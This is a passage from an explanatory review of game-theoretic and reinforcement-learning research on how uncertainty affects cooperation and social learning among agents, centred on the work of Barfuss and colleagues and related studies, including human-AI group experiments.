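LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd (2019), in *Categorization and Cooperation across Games*, let the agents' perception change. Their agents play many games, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5 and a lone defector gets x, which varies between 0 and 1. Games with x below 0.5 are stag hunts, and those with x above 0.5 are prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent divides the games into two categories, low and high temptation, and cooperates only in those it categorizes as low. If it sets the boundary above x = 0.5, it treats some prisoner's dilemmas as stag hunts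 and cooperates in them.

Selection worked against cooperation when the position of the line changed by random mutation and successful agents multiplied. No line above 0.5 was stable, and the lowest available line prevailed in the long run, which could mean defecting in every game. This supports Barfuss and Mann's doubts about evolution.

Imitation led to a different result. In simulations with 50 agents, those who earned less than the average in what they took to be the same situation adjusted their line by watching more successful agents. The line settled at 0.567 on average, so the agents cooperated in about 13% of prisoner's dilemmas. They earned about 0.284, compared with at most 0.25 for agents who could tell all the games apart. But when only agents who had cooperated with a defector imitated others, everyone ended up defecting. Self-interested agents can therefore keep confusing some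 games in a way that benefits them, without a regulator, but only under some learning rules.

### Calming a contest

Uncertainty can also affect whether learning settles. Barfuss and Mann returned to the two-state Matching Pennies game, in which the keeper and kicker sometimes swap roles and cannot both gain by cooperating.

When the agents observed the state perfectly and explored very little (β′ = 200, γ = 0.9), learning was unstable. It was still unstable at ν = 0.25, though the rewards seemed to swing less. When both states looked the same, so that neither agent could tell which role it was playing, the rewards quickly settled at zero, but the policies had still not reached the fixed point after 1,000 steps.

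The rules of the game explain this. Suppose that agent 1 goes left with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, whatever their roles. Agent 1 swaps roles by going left as keeper or right as kicker, so in the long run it spends a share 1 − p of the time as keeper and p as kicker. Its average reward is then

−(2p − 1)² · (2q − 1)

If agent 2 favours left, agent 1 loses unless it plays each side half the time. Once it does, both agents spend equal time in each role, and agent 2's losses as keeper cancel any gains from its bias as kicker. Agent 2 then gains nothing by changing its policy, and only exploration moves it, weakly, towards the middle.

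More exploration, like hiding the state, can stabilise this game. In the 2019 experiments of Barfuss and colleagues, Q-learners that saw the state but explored much more settled down at the same discount factor of 0.9. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied actor-critic learners that saw the state perfectly. Without exploration, their learning became chaotic when they weighted the future heavily. Modest exploration brought all ten sampled runs at γ = 0.95 to a fixed point where each agent plays both sides equally.

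Exploration also helped cooperation in their second game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which any defection degrades the environment for a while. Only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation when agents explored little, but all of them did when agents explored moderately, because mutual defection was no longer stable. Noise in the uncertain social dilemma never has this effect. Too much exploration, however, undermined cooperation because agents could no longer maintain a strong preference for it.

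### Evidence from other models

The uncertain social dilemma may be an unusually favourable case. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compares populations in which everyone knows the state of the environment with populations in which nobody does. Both states are prisoner's dilemmas, but cooperation is worth more in one of them. Players react to what happened in the previous round, and successful strategies spread by imitation.

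They began with 64 games in which the players' actions fully determine the next state. In 21 of these, information made no difference to cooperation. In a clear majority of the others, it increased cooperation when success had a noticeable influence on which strategies spread. Ignorance had a sizeable benefit in only two games, and only for some parameter values. They found the same pattern in a wider search of 46,656 games that included random transitions. Information helped in most of these games, and where ignorance helped, the benefit was often small.

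In one of the two exceptions, any defection in the better state moves the players to the worse state, which they can leave only if at least one of them cooperates. Players who do not know the state mostly adopt Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which sustains cooperation. Players who know the state can also use slight variants of this strategy. These variants spread by chance and sometimes allow defectors to invade.

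This mechanism differs from the one in Barfuss and Mann's model. The average of two prisoner's dilemmas is another prisoner's dilemma, so confusing them cannot make cooperation the better choice in a single round. For that, agents have to confuse a prisoner's dilemma with something like a Stag Hunt. The agents also learn differently in the two models, and it is unclear which model is closer to human behaviour. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62% of people's strategic choices, which leaves many choices that other kinds of learning could explain.

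Experiments with public goods games have had mixed results. In these games, players pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor and shared equally. The factor determines whether contributing is worthwhile. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024), learners had only noisy information about it. With a factor of 3.5, noise reduced the cooperation rate from 0.98 to 0.40. But in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024), the same amount of noise increased average cooperation across the games. Where informed agents already cooperate, noise can only reduce cooperation, as it does at first in the Stag Hunt. It can raise the average only if informed agents would defect in some of the games.

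Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, varied the amount of information instead of its accuracy. They placed 2,500 learners on a grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 to 12 neighbours and could see how many had cooperated. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. In networks where some agents have many more connections than others, agents with four connections cooperated most, and the best-connected agents hardly cooperated.

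Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. An agent with 12 neighbours has to learn what to do in 13 situations, and some of these are so rare that agents had not learned them after two million rounds. In support of this, a higher learning rate increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods and reduced it in small ones. An agent with infinite memory would not have this problem with rare situations.

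However, the number of neighbours also determines how many partners an agent plays with and how many payoffs go into its average reward. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of information from that of group size. That would require keeping the number of partners fixed and varying how many of them the agent can see.

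## Does uncertainty make it worth learning from each other?

In the uncertain social dilemma, noise could help agents because it hid their chances to exploit each other. Noise can also help when agents have no reason to exploit each other, because one agent's choice is a clue to what it has seen. Learning from others' behaviour is called social learning. Laland (2004) listed "copy when uncertain" among the strategies that theory predicts for animals and people. Many models build such rules in from the start. In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, accepted by *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) instead ask whether agents can learn these rules from reward alone, and how long that takes.

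### Guessing a hidden state

The environment is in state A or state B. An agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the state and loses 1 for choosing the other. The state is drawn at random each round, so the agent's current choice does not affect later rewards.

The agent sees only a noisy signal. Picture A at position 0 on a line and B at position 1. The signal is a reading from a bell curve centred on the true state, and the agent perceives only which of four bands it falls in:

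- below −0.5, a strong signal for A
- from −0.5 to 0.5, a weak signal for A
- from 0.5 to 1.5, a weak signal for B
- above 1.5, a strong signal for B

The agent doesn't know what the bands mean and has to learn from its rewards how to respond to each.

The model has two kinds of uncertainty. Observational uncertainty is the width σ of the bell curve, and state uncertainty is the probability of the less likely state, B, and is greatest at 0.5. Barfuss and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traveller choosing between two restaurants. Observational uncertainty is high if the menu and the smell from the kitchen reveal little about which is better today. State uncertainty is high if the traveller likes both cuisines equally, and low if one restaurant is nearly always the better choice.

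In the two-agent version, a coin toss decides which agent chooses first. This leader sees only its own signal. The follower sees a separate signal about the same state, as well as the leader's choice. Each agent is rewarded only for its own choice, so the leader has no reason to mislead the follower.

### When copying pays

Suppose that both states are equally likely and σ = 1. The bell curve then gives these probabilities:

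| Signal | Points to the true state | Points to the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 31% | 7% |
| Weak | 38% | 24% |

An agent that follows its own signal is right 31 + 38 = 69% of the time, so the odds that the leader is right are about 2.2 to 1. The odds that a signal is right are only 1.6 to 1 if it is weak, but 4.6 to 1 if it is strong. When the leader's choice contradicts the follower's signal, the follower should therefore copy the leader if the signal is weak and trust the signal if it is strong. Copying against a weak signal is right 59% of the time.

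A follower that uses this rule is right when it has a correct strong signal (31%), or when it has a weak signal of either kind (62%) and the leader is right (69%). It is therefore right with probability 0.31 + 0.62 · 0.69, or about 74%. Its average reward is 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the leader or for an agent on its own. The agents take turns at random, so each earns 0.43 on average, about 13% more than it would alone.

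The learners in the paper found the same rule. With equally likely states, they learned to copy when uncertain at all noise levels above about σ = 0.19. Their gain over single agents peaked at 14%, near σ = 1.4, and they never did worse.

The peak is at a fairly high noise level because the paper measures the gain relative to a single agent's earnings, which fall as noise increases. By the same arithmetic, the largest absolute gain is 0.05 per choice, at about σ = 0.9. Barfuss and colleagues attribute the decline beyond σ = 1.4 to the other agent's choices becoming less reliable. The follower also has fewer occasions to copy, because readings spread beyond the two middle bands and weak signals become rarer. At σ = 3, only 26% of signals are weak.

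### When one state is likelier

If A is more likely than B, an agent has a reason to choose A before it sees anything. Barfuss and colleagues were surprised by how many different copying rules then emerged. When B had a probability of 0.42, the learned behaviour changed at these noise levels:

| Noise σ | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.78 | The follower begins to copy a choice of B against its own weak signal for A. It already copied a choice of A against a weak signal for B. |
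| 1.22 | The leader stops acting on weak signals for B. |
| 1.98 | The follower begins to copy a choice of A even against a strong signal for B. |
| 2.68 | The follower stops copying a choice of B against its own weak signal for A. |
| 3.11 | The leader ignores all signals for B and always chooses A. |

Bayes's rule, which the equations use to calculate average rewards, explains all five changes. Before any signal, the odds in favour of A are 0.58 to 0.42, or 1.38 to 1. At σ = 1.22, a weak signal for B favours B by almost exactly the same odds, so the two cancel out. With more noise, the signal is too weak to outweigh the leader's initial reason to choose A. The other four changes also occur where the evidence for A and B is evenly balanced. The variety of rules therefore comes from the task, and the learners found the best response to each situation without being given the rules.

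The table also shows why the gain from pairing eventually disappears. Once the leader always chooses A, its choice reveals nothing about its signal. The gain is smaller when one state is much more likely than the other, and it stayed below 10% when B had a probability of 0.1 or less.

### Two ways to learn

Barfuss and colleagues compare two update rules. In the model-based rule, an agent changes its policy as if it knew the expected reward for each action:

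new X(o, a) ∝ X(o, a) · exp[α · R̄(o, a)]

The notation is as before, and the learning rate α is 0.25. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. Unlike the 2022 equations, this rule has no exploration term, so the agents can become almost certain of their choices.

The model-free rule weights each reward by how often the agent experiences it:

new X(o, a) ∝ X(o, a) · exp[α · P(o) · X(o, a) · R̄(o, a)]

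P(o) is the share of steps in which the agent observes o. An agent therefore learns slowly about rare signals and about actions it seldom takes. The 2025 equations for step-by-step learners also weight updates by the probability of choosing an action.

A single agent that sees a weak signal for A at σ = 1 earns 0.23 on average by choosing A and loses the same amount by choosing B. Each update under the model-based rule adds 0.25 · 0.46, or about 0.11, to the log-odds of choosing A. The model-free rule adds only about 0.018 per update, because the agent sees this signal in 31% of steps and splits its experience between two actions.

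Both learning rules led to the same final rewards, but model-free learning took 10 to 100 times as long. Barfuss and colleagues counted learning as finished when the policies changed by less than one millionth per update. By this measure, model-based pairs learned about twice as fast as single agents, and model-free pairs about half as fast. Learning slowed sharply wherever the best rule changed, such as near the threshold in the social dilemma.

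Agents typically reached 98% of their final reward in about a tenth of the time their policies took to settle. Model-based pairs needed only 3 to 30 updates to reach 98% of a single agent's final reward. Model-free pairs took roughly as long to reach that level as a single model-free agent did. The slowest learning has the least effect on reward because it happens where two actions are almost equally good.

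### Is learning together really faster?

The twofold speed advantage of model-based pairs depends on how the paper scales rewards. Each round has two steps and each agent acts in only one, so its average reward per step would be half that of a single agent making equally good choices. To correct for this, Barfuss and colleagues double the rewards in the two-agent version, which they say amounts to assuming that waiting takes no time.

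The correction makes the final rewards comparable, but it also affects the speed of learning. In the model-based rule, R̄(o, a) is the average reward when the agent acts, so steps spent waiting do not lower the average. The rule multiplies this reward by the learning rate α, so doubling either has the same effect.

At high noise levels, the doubling accounts for the whole advantage. When the states are equally likely and σ is above about 1.5, the slowest thing to learn is how to respond to a weak signal without seeing anyone else's choice. A leader and a single agent face the same problem here, so without the doubling they would learn it at the same speed. At σ = 1, the slowest thing to learn is to copy the leader when one's own weak signal disagrees, which earns only 0.17 on average. Without the doubling, a pair would then take about a third longer to learn than a single agent.

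Barfuss and colleagues explain the advantage differently, arguing that an agent with a model of its environment can use the other agent's choice and the two rewards from each round. But a leader chooses before it sees the other agent's choice, so that choice cannot help the leader learn its own task.

For model-free agents, the doubling does compensate for waiting, because P(o) includes the steps in which an agent does nothing. These agents still learn more slowly in pairs because they have to learn separately how to lead and how to follow. An agent in a pair leads in only a quarter of all steps, so in that role it sees each signal a quarter as often as a single agent does. Doubling the reward raises its learning speed from a quarter to half that of a single agent.

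The comparison also omits the experience a real agent would need to build a model. Barfuss and colleagues leave the model-building process for future work. They expect the order of speeds to hold in noisy simulations, but their reason again relies on the doubled reward.

Barfuss argues in a talk abstract that results from such equations hold across whole families of learning algorithms. Both kinds of learner found the copying rules, which supports his claim. The effect of pairing on speed does not support it, because that effect depends on the update rule and on how rewards are scaled.

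### People and AI systems

Barfuss and colleagues infer from their results that, in groups of people and AI systems, AI with explicit models of the world should speed up collective learning, while purely reactive AI may slow it down. They also suggest that model-based AI may be better at building on what others have learned.

Their model does not test any of this, because it has no people or AI systems and both agents in a pair always use the same update rule. A test would have to pair a model-based agent with a model-free one and measure how each affected the other's learning. The model also has only two agents and an environment whose rules never change. It does show that reward can lead even simple learners to copy, without a built-in tendency to imitate.

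There is evidence that people learn to copy in this way. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, ran six experiments with 1,941 participants. In one, the majority usually chose the better option for some participants and the worse one for others. When participants then chose between two new options, 92% of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30% of the second.

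The evidence that AI systems need a world model to learn from others is weaker. Barfuss and colleagues cite *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020), which placed novices among experts in simulated environments where rewards were hard to find. Model-free novices mostly failed to learn from the experts because watching them brought no reward to learn from. They succeeded when they were also trained to predict what they would see next. This supports the value of prediction, but the novices' failure doesn't occur in Barfuss's model, where model-free agents learn to copy, only more slowly.

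*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) later found no such benefit in a larger survival game, in which agents gather resources and make tools. Agents that could not see the expert completed 15.4 tasks on average. Those that could see it completed 14.4, or 15.4 if they were also trained to predict. But the expert completed only 15.8, so there was little left to learn from it.

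Even if an AI system makes copying easier, the group may not benefit. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 people in a slowly changing world. They can learn what works on their own, which carries a penalty, or copy other people or an AI system without one. The AI system holds only what the population as a whole knew one step earlier. In the long run, the population is no better adapted than one without copying, because copying leaves fewer people gathering new information. Barfuss's agents avoid this problem because each always receives its own signal without a penalty.

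In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied real groups of people and AI agents. Players took turns to guess a hidden word, scoring points for guesses close to it in meaning, and each saw the best guess from the previous round. Mixed groups of people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model released in 2025, averaged 88 points, compared with 65 for Gemini-only groups. The mixed groups also did better overall than all-human groups, although the all-human groups caught up in the last rounds. Gemini scored higher when it played with people, while people's own scores hardly changed. Li and colleagues attribute Gemini's improvement to the greater variety of people's guesses, which led the AI agents out of areas where they would have kept searching. The experiment did not compare AI systems with and without world models, so it does not test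 Barfuss's inference about them.
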